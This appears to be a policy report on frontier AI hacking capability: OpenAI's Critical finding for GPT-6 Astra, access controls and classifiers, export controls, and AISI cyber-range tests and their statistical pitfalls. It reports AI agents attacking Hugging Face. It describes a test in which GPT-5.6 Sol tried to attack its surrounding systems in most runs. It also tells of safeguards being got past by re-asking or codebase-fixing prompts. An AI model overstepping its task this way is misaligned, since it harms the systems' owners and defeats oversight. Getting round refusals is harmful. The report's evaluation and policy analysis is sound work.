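OpenAI announced on 7 August that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

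Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had much stronger evidence than it had for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because the testers saw Astra do a large part of what the threshold describes. But the threshold also refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's announcement gave details of only a few.

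OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had adequate safeguards, but its pause came before it found that Astra was Critical. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. Fortune (2026) reported that it used the time to add monitoring and isolate its test environments. OpenAI then resumed smaller training runs but held back a large one for future versions of Astra. It restarted that run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. OpenAI can argue that its new controls had already met the framework's condition. Still, nobody has yet seen how it would carry out a halt prompted by a Critical finding.

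Before the release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its refusals. The model refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including tighter limits for accounts it considers risky and monitoring across conversations.

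OpenAI also considered what the model might do without a malicious user. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. A model may behave differently outside a test, so OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and stops tasks that look unauthorised.

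OpenAI began releasing Astra to the public on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported two days earlier that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. Other defenders were to get them later through Daybreak Blue, part of the company's Daybreak access programme. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

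OpenAI's exploit-writing results are for the version of the model that Daybreak Blue users would get, which has fewer restrictions than the ordinary version. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it doesn't show how much the ordinary version would help a criminal. The announcement mentioned outside testers of the safeguards but didn't name them, and it named no outside body that had checked the Critical finding.

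### How structured access works

All of these releases used some form of structured access, which means giving a capability only to vetted users, or in stages. A developer first sorts requests by how dangerous they are. It then decides which users may make which requests, and watches what they do with the answers. Anthropic's plan of April 2026 had three categories:

| Category | Example | Rule for models on general sale | Rule for Glasswing partners |
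|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Finding flaws in software | No general block planned | Monitoring without automatic blocks |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Block in many or most cases | Monitoring without automatic blocks |
| Prohibited use | Developing computer worms | Block | Monitoring without automatic blocks |

OpenAI's categories for GPT-5.3-Codex were similar to Anthropic's but set the boundaries differently. OpenAI treated a model searching for flaws largely on its own as high-risk, while Anthropic put finding flaws in its mildest category. The same security testing job could therefore be routine at Anthropic but require identity checks at OpenAI.

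Developers use classifiers, which are programs that assign text to categories, because sorting requests by hand would be far too slow. OpenAI used two for GPT-5.3-Codex. A fast one picked out anything related to cybersecurity. Then a slower one, a language model that reasons about the text, decided how dangerous the request or answer was.

On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the second classifier caught 88.8% of the dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. If such a set contained 100 dangerous answers, the classifier would catch about 89 of them and also flag about 280 harmless ones. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss fewer attacks. False alarms inconvenience defenders and make real attackers harder to find, because staff have more warnings to review. Ordinary traffic is easier to classify than this test set, so the everyday error rate is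 probably lower.

Vetting helps where classifiers cannot, because people can make the same request for good or bad reasons. OpenAI admits verified users to its Trusted Access programme for work such as penetration testing, where a company pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. But a verified user can still turn criminal, and a criminal may use a false identity or return after a ban. OpenAI therefore continues to monitor trusted users and removes those who frequently ask for plainly harmful actions. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, although this is a drawback for customers with confidential code.

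### Why refusing by topic fails

Linder and colleagues show why making a model refuse whole topics, such as exploits or hidden software, works badly in cybersecurity, though it could save a developer much of this effort. They compared two nearly identical requests about making software start automatically, one for Windows computers and the other for a type of Cisco network device.

Three widely used attack classifications, including MITRE ATT&CK, put the Windows and Cisco requests in the same category, but the study's experts rated them differently. Windows administrators often need programs to start automatically, the method takes little skill, and antivirus software would probably detect any abuse. Legitimate users make the Cisco request less often, it requires expert knowledge, and an attack on the device would be harder to detect. A rule based only on topic would either refuse ordinary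 administrators along with likely attackers or help both.

The researchers instead propose combining several ratings in an explicit rule. Their strictest example allows a request only if its potential for harm is low and its benefit to defenders is at least moderate. A looser rule could also factor in how often defenders make such requests. Because the rule is explicit, a company could show it to an auditor and explain any refusal. It could also give verified users a more permissive rule, or partially answer a request instead of refusing it.

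Linder and colleagues had experts rate the requests by hand, and even they sometimes disagreed. An automated system is unlikely to do better without many good examples to learn from. The UK AI Security Institute partly funded the study, though the researchers state that the views are their own.

The method can also miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps, a risk that OpenAI called "under-studied" in February. By September, the company was giving Astra's safeguards more context from earlier conversations. Topic is still useful for deciding which conversations to examine more closely, and OpenAI's fast classifier uses it that way. A mistake at that stage takes some computing time but does not deprive a defender of an answer.

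### The US government cuts off access

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, citing national security. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

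Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which it described as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had seen a demonstration in which this method found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too, so the method gave attackers little new. It warned that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a narrow weakness, almost all new releases would stop.

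This is Anthropic's account of the dispute, and the government published little. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, instead linked the order to the models' abilities, after US security agencies said that Mythos had found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. A test score could not have settled whether the government was worried about capability, as Bertuzzi's explanation implies, or about a failure of safeguards, as Anthropic's does. Anthropic's best reply to the safeguards concern was that the failure produced almost no uplift.

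The US government began easing its controls in late June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some users (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). This was an odd standard for a decision about software safety, and a European hospital could not tell from it what would make its access secure in future.

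OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. The United States also restricted its GPT-5.6 and then withdrew the restrictions, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

### Europe asks for a way in

Europe had trouble getting access even without an export ban. Bertuzzi reported that European authorities and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained restricted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing only after intense lobbying. The AI Act did not help much, because the Commission has no power to make a company supply a hospital or a national cybersecurity agency.

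In its Action Plan of July 2026, the European Commission accepted that safety can justify limits on access. It objected that providers often do not explain how they choose who gets in. It promised a European Blueprint for structured access, which it would write with ENISA by the end of 2026. The Blueprint is meant to set out:

- criteria for different kinds of applicants, such as public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security firms and researchers
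- security conditions, so that wider access does not make misuse easier
- a way for providers to tell European organisations early about planned access programmes
- steps the EU would take if a provider or a foreign government withdrew access

As of late November, the Commission does not appear to have published the Blueprint. It will not create new duties for providers, but it may still influence them, because the Code of Practice names staged access as a possible safeguard and a company that follows the Blueprint could use this to support its case to the AI Office. But a US company could not use European guidance as a reason to ignore a US export order. The contingency steps may therefore be the most useful part, if they include alternatives that European defenders can use. The Commission is also considering joint purchasing, which would give European buyers more bargaining power with a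 provider but not with a foreign government.

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, also plan to set up a secure testing platform by the end of the year. Hospitals, energy companies and public authorities could use it to test how well a model detects attacks or repairs flaws before they connect the model to their own systems. The platform would include cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks safely. The Commission wants to adapt existing ranges where it can.

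Participants would have to bring their own access to a model and pay their own costs. The platform will therefore be more useful to organisations that already have access than to those still waiting for it. It will not check whether models comply with the AI Act, since the Commission plans a separate evaluation capacity for that work.

### Is restriction protection or privilege?

The best argument for restricting Mythos Preview was that it gave defenders time. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the industry needed to prepare before such cyber abilities became common. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could use the model to attack every major operating system and browser.

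Defenders have limited time, however, and their head start helps only if they install repairs before attackers catch up. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also believed that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the best tools, but it had admitted or invited only about 200 by June. Those already in the programme now had more difficulty checking and repairing all the flaws than finding them.

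One objection is that a company that calls its product very dangerous should not sell it at all. Withholding Mythos Preview would have left thousands of flaws unrepaired until another model, perhaps an attacker's, found them. The objection is stronger for Fable and Astra, which the companies sold to the general public and whose safety depends on safeguards that attackers keep testing. Governments allow the sale of some dangerous goods, such as explosives, but they normally issue the licences themselves. With these models, the sellers decided whether the product was safe enough and who qualified to buy the stronger version.

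The charge that restricting access favours US companies is partly true. The well-known launch partners of Project Glasswing are nearly all American. Anthropic had a practical reason to start with them because much of the world runs on their software, and Europeans benefit when Microsoft or Apple repairs it. But a European maker of specialised hospital software outside the programme gets no such benefit for its own code, while a competitor inside the programme can repair flaws months earlier. The June expansion reduced this problem but did not remove it.

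Restricting a model can also be good marketing, because a model too dangerous for the public sounds more impressive than one anybody can buy. OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 in 2019 out of caution, but the model proved harmless. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's case different because Anthropic feared something specific, while OpenAI's fear was vague. Mozilla's experience with Firefox supports him, since it shows that the danger was more than marketing. Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping the model off the market. None of this rules out a commercial motive, but such a motive would not make the model's ability any less dangerous.

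The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic has described in general terms what its partners have in common, but an organisation that it turns away cannot tell whether it failed a security check, seemed too unimportant or had to wait. Some details must stay private because they would help criminals pass the vetting, but developers could safely publish their main criteria, how long decisions take and how many applicants they accept from each country. They do not need to wait for the Commission's Blueprint to do so.

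## How are models tested for cyber capability before release, and by whom?

Developers do most of the hacking tests on their own models, and government institutes and specialist firms test some of the same models before release. The tests range from written questions to simulated company networks that a model has to take over without help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of the most detailed results. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Neither AISI nor the specialist firms can block a release. Most of the leading testers are outside the EU, and the European Commission wants to build up a European alternative from 2027.

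### From written questions to simulated networks

In the simplest test, a tester asks a model a set of questions, such as what kind of flaw a piece of code contains, and counts the correct answers. Such tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, but they measure knowledge, and a model that can name a flaw may still be unable to exploit it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute has tracked models' cyber ability since 2023, starting with chat-based probing and moving to harder tests as models improved.

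In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a "flag", usually a short string of text, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model must exploit the weakness to retrieve it. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technical people who are new to security, such as data analysts, to tasks for experts with more than ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks. In a later comparison, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% at expert level and Mythos Preview 68.6%, which is too close to rank them with confidence.

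Some tests give partial credit. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to progress from crashing the program to running code of its own choice. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave this test to the Chinese model Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. This difference matters more than the 32% score suggests, because an attacker who completes the final stage can take over the target.

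Testers can also give a model real products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, each with a goal that testers can verify. Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were rough, since Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and 30% of the medium ones. Neither model solved any in the highest difficulty category.

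These tests can expose flaws that put real users at risk. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device, and Irregular is reporting them to the affected companies and projects. The browser test ran without one of the browser's usual layers of protection, so the browser flaw alone would not have let an attacker take over an ordinary user's browser.

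Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several leading models to look for mistakes in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They fixed several, including one in the cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise showed how models can help in a defended environment, but it wasn't a standard test for comparing them.

Testers use simulated networks called cyber ranges to see whether a model can link many actions into one attack. The model may have to explore the network, steal login details and move between computers before it reaches its target, and a mistake at any stage can leave it stuck. Testers count how many steps it completes and how often it reaches the target.

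Uplift studies, like the imaginary trial with Heron, compare how well people do with and without a model. They need many participants and take longer to organise than automated tests. In AISI's range tests, the model works alone, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the newest test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The Code of Practice defines cyber offence partly as lowering the barriers for attackers. A model that completes an attack alone clearly lowers them, but one that fails alone might still be very useful to a person who can help it past the difficult steps.

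### How testers set up a run

A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a program, called a scaffold, that carries out its commands and returns the results. Tests on *The Last Ones*, AISI's best-known range, use a fairly simple scaffold. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model alternates between reasoning and acting in a simulated environment with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common security tools. Long runs produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the scaffold condenses the earlier parts.

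Testers also decide how many attempts a model gets and how many tokens it may use in each. AISI's limits depend on the test:

| AISI test | Attempts by recent models | Token limit per attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier capture-the-flag tasks | 5 per task | 2.5 million | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Harder capture-the-flag tasks | 5 per task | 50 million | Share of attempts that succeed |
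| The Last Ones | 10 | 100 million | Steps completed, and attempts that reach the end |

A larger token budget lets a model try more approaches and correct more of its mistakes. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and, by AISI's estimate, $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so most serious attackers could afford to use more tokens.

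Repeating a test shows how reliable a model is. Irregular reports that Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage operations, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The average success rate would matter most to a company that wants dependable automated security testing, but the number of scenarios completed at least once is more relevant for a criminal who can keep trying without getting caught.

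As in the Heron example, testers usually measure capability without the model's safeguards. For their comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with safeguards off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. To test the safeguards themselves, testers switch them all on and try to defeat them, as they did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

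Testers also choose whether to give a model internet access, which makes a test more realistic but can let the model reach real systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident of this kind. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers, divided into four sections. The model has to complete 32 steps to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

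In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a later saved version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten, up from two in AISI's first report on it.

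Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model's true rate were 45%, it would finish three or fewer attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The rise from three to six could therefore be partly luck. Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial technology, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but the newer version did in three of ten attempts. The April version got stuck in the part of the range made up of office computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

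The Last Ones is easier than attacking a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, faces no security staff or defensive tools, and is not penalised for setting off alarms. The designers also included a route to the data. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against good defences.

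No model could finish the range in March. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had finished it, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts. The test had become much less useful for telling the strongest models apart, and AISI was already building harder ones.

### How fast the ability grows

AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It tests the model on capture-the-flag and similar tasks of different lengths, then uses the success rates to estimate the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The model may be much faster or slower than the expert.

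In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. A length of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. At the faster rate, task length would grow almost sixfold between the yearly framework reviews that the Code requires.

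Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Since no task was longer than 12 hours, AISI could not determine the task length at which the model's reliability would begin to fall.

The estimates also depend on how long the tasks take human experts, which AISI measured for just over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate for the rest. Still, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's separate software engineering tests. The evidence for a doubling time of months is good, but basing a regulation on the exact number would be a mistake.

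### Zero Energy

AISI designed the Zero Energy range to remain a useful test for longer than The Last Ones. It spent five months building the range with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators and software that protects individual machines. The builders did not deliberately include a way in. The model has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without instructions on how to do so.

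AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had done it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
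| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a technical fault cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. Luck is an unlikely explanation for 12 successes in a row, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that only about once in 20 tries. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would do on a different one.

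Much like researchers, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because this behaviour suggested abilities that the test had not measured.

Other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, and nobody monitored the network or responded to alerts. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now use. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them any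 passwords. The next version of the test will correct this error and test models from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That seems fair, because a company that nobody monitors at night has no active defenders for several hours a day, as in the test.

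### How far behind are open models?

Developers cannot monitor or recall open-weight models after release, so defenders have as long to prepare as these models take to catch up with closed ones.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It compared each open model with the closed models that performed similarly and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On the cyber ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of almost seven months. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so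 the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Kimi K3, released in July, finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, the first open-weight model known to have done so. It completed 17 steps on average, about as many as Opus 4.6, which was then about five months old, so the result fits AISI's estimate. An attacker who can download such a model may need it to succeed only once.

If the gap stays the same, open models could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. Haigh expects them to do so during 2027. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

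### Who gets to test, and when

Developers have the best access because they can test a model throughout its training, with or without safeguards. Outsiders usually learn the details much later. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it began releasing the model. Six days later, it expanded the alignment section to explain more of the tests' limitations, so anyone who had relied on the original to decide whether to use Astra had a less complete account.

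AISI often gets access to models before launch, but how early varies. It is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, yet it depends on developers' cooperation. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, and the results became public on 1 December.

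AISI completed 12 runs on Zero Energy in four days, but the Code treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. AISI may have done other tests at other times. OpenAI had already classified the model's predecessor as Critical, so the result probably didn't change how OpenAI rated the new model. But if the test had revealed an unexpected danger, OpenAI would have had only a few days to respond without delaying the launch.

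CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, assessed Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. The case shows how little an evaluator can do once a developer has set a release date. Its developer, Moonshot AI, made the model available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI released preliminary results on 23 July, after running only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. This gave defenders a few days' warning before a release that nobody could reverse. When the US government did cut off access to two of Anthropic's models in June, it used export controls, a power separate from CAISI's testing role.

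Specialist firms work more closely with developers. Irregular tested Astra together with OpenAI and thanked the company for allowing such a detailed evaluation. Despite this collaboration, Irregular found that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", though it also reported that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Developers can use such findings to change a model or its safeguards, but they decide whether to do so. A regulator reading such a report would want to know who paid for it, who chose the tests and whether the firm was free to publish an unfavourable result.

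Companies also supply the test environments. SpecterOps designed and built AISI's earlier ranges, and SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones. A government can therefore buy some of what it needs to start testing, but a developer that buys the same scenarios could train its models on them.

### Europe's planned evaluation capacity

The European Commission's Action Plan calls it urgent to have some of this testing expertise in Europe. The plan doesn't examine why most leading evaluators are elsewhere, but some reasons are clear. The companies with the most capable hacking models are American, and evaluators need their cooperation to test a model before release. Britain set up AISI in 2023, which gave it time to hire specialists, build cyber ranges and gain developers' trust. Europe has plenty of security experts, as the Commission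 points out, but they have had fewer chances to work on unreleased models.

The cost of running the models is a much smaller obstacle than designing the range. At the median price, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. The range took five months to design and needed people who understood both corporate networks and AI, and models beat it as soon as AISI used it.

The Commission will launch a call to set up the model evaluation body it plans for 2027. Besides cybersecurity, the body could work on other systemic risks, such as those from biotechnology. Its staff would test what models can do and how well developers' safeguards work, and warn of new dangers early. Developers could use it as an external evaluator under the Code, and its work would support the AI Office. It won't be a conformity assessment body, so a good result would not amount to official approval of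 a model.

A developer might be less open with evaluators who also help the AI Office, and the AI Office might doubt an evaluation if the developer had chosen the tests. Clear rules on payment, publication and access to results would help with both problems. The Commission calls the new capacity "a European choice", which implies that developers could still use evaluators elsewhere. If they all did, Europe would have paid for expertise that was rarely used to test models before release.

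The Commission also promises to propose criteria for third-party evaluators under the Code and to clarify what qualifications they need, but its list of key actions gives no date for this. A developer can skip outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Vague criteria make that exception easier to claim, while very strict ones could leave almost nobody who qualifies. The Commission will have to decide how much of a firm's income may come from the developers it tests. It should also decide whether a foreign government's institute, such as AISI, can count as an independent evaluator. AISI doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it has more experience than a new European body could gain in its first year.

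## How can a capability test mislead a regulator?

A capability test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Testers who make too few attempts, or stop them too early, tend to miss abilities. Testing on an undefended simulated network can overstate the danger, because attacks can succeed there that a security team would have stopped. Even an accurate score can mislead a regulator who takes it as a forecast of how the model will behave.

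### Too few attempts

Testers often run their hardest tests only about ten times, because each attempt can take many hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). A model with a 7% success rate would finish three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts, and a model with a 65% rate would finish three or fewer times about as rarely.

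A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). A tester who sees ten failures in ten attempts therefore can't confidently rule out that the model succeeds one time in four.

Attackers may also try more often than testers do. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts will see only failures about 90% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 300 failures in a row. At $85 per attempt, the price of a long run with Claude Opus 4.6, those attempts would cost about $25,000, which a large developer can easily afford for its most important tests.

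This calculation exaggerates the danger if the attempts are not independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail the hundredth time for the same reason as the first, and a real target's defenders may notice the early failures and fix the flaw. Small samples can make a model look more or less capable than it is, but a regulator who sees ten failures should worry mainly that the test missed an ability the model has.

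A regulator can ask for the number of attempts and the confidence interval behind each score. To allocate attempts more carefully, testers can use optstop, a tool published by AISI that runs a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. But more attempts on one network reveal little about how a model would do on another, so a tester who can make 300 attempts may learn more from making 30 on each of ten networks.

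### Too small a budget

A test also ends when the model runs out of tokens. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing firm Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

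AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two figures, so each doubling adds between five and six percentage points. At that rate, 100 million tokens would bring the model to about 35%. If a safety framework required stronger safeguards at 25%, the model would be far below the threshold when tested with 2 million tokens and above it with 50 million or 100 million.

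A tight token limit reduces a model's performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, and would use billions on one that takes a week. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about two hours to about 14.

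A small budget also understates progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* therefore recommends comparing generations of models over a wide range of budgets, with the same budget for each model.

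Elicitation can also be weak because the model refuses tasks or has poor tools. Some of a model's ability may appear only after release, when users build better software around it or tokens become cheaper. The weights stay the same, but the release-day score becomes a less and less accurate guide to what people can do with the model.

More tokens do not always improve a model's results. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Extra tokens help more on hacking tasks because a model can check whether its exploit works and try again. In AISI's hacking tests, the software also reported whether the model had completed the task. This feedback helped the models, but a real attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked too.

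Testers can solve much of this problem by publishing success rates at different budgets instead of a single score. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the model can probably do more. If it has flattened, a larger budget for the same setup is unlikely to reveal much. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so cost is a weak reason to test only with a small budget, although the total rises with the number of tasks and repeats.

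Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $20 each and two succeed, each success costs $100. A regulator can compare this figure with what a criminal might earn from an attack, which is hard to do with a success rate. The figure leaves out the cost of setting up the attack and the chance that a failed attempt alerts the victim.

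### Nobody defends the network

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, but nobody was responding to alerts during the test. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that an attacker would also have to gain initial access and "avoid or outpace" the defenders.

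The result therefore overstates the danger to a bank whose security team works day and night. For other organisations, the danger depends largely on how long an attack takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and Engadget reports that its fastest took five hours and 18 minutes. If a company had no security staff on duty from eight in the evening to eight in the morning, those 12 hours would be enough for the fastest run but not for a median one. If it also had none on duty over the weekend, the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning would be enough for either.

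A simplified simulation can also make attacks look harder than they are. According to Help Net Security, the simulated company, Zero Energy, had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that many companies accumulate. Users can be tricked, and old systems may have unpatched flaws, so some real companies would be easier to attack.

Testers could make their test networks more realistic by adding active defenders and recording when the model first sets off an alarm. A regulator could then distinguish an attack that a security team would have had ten hours to stop from one that the team would have discovered only afterwards. Until then, a successful attack on an undefended test network is still good evidence about unmonitored networks.

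### Tests that models have outgrown

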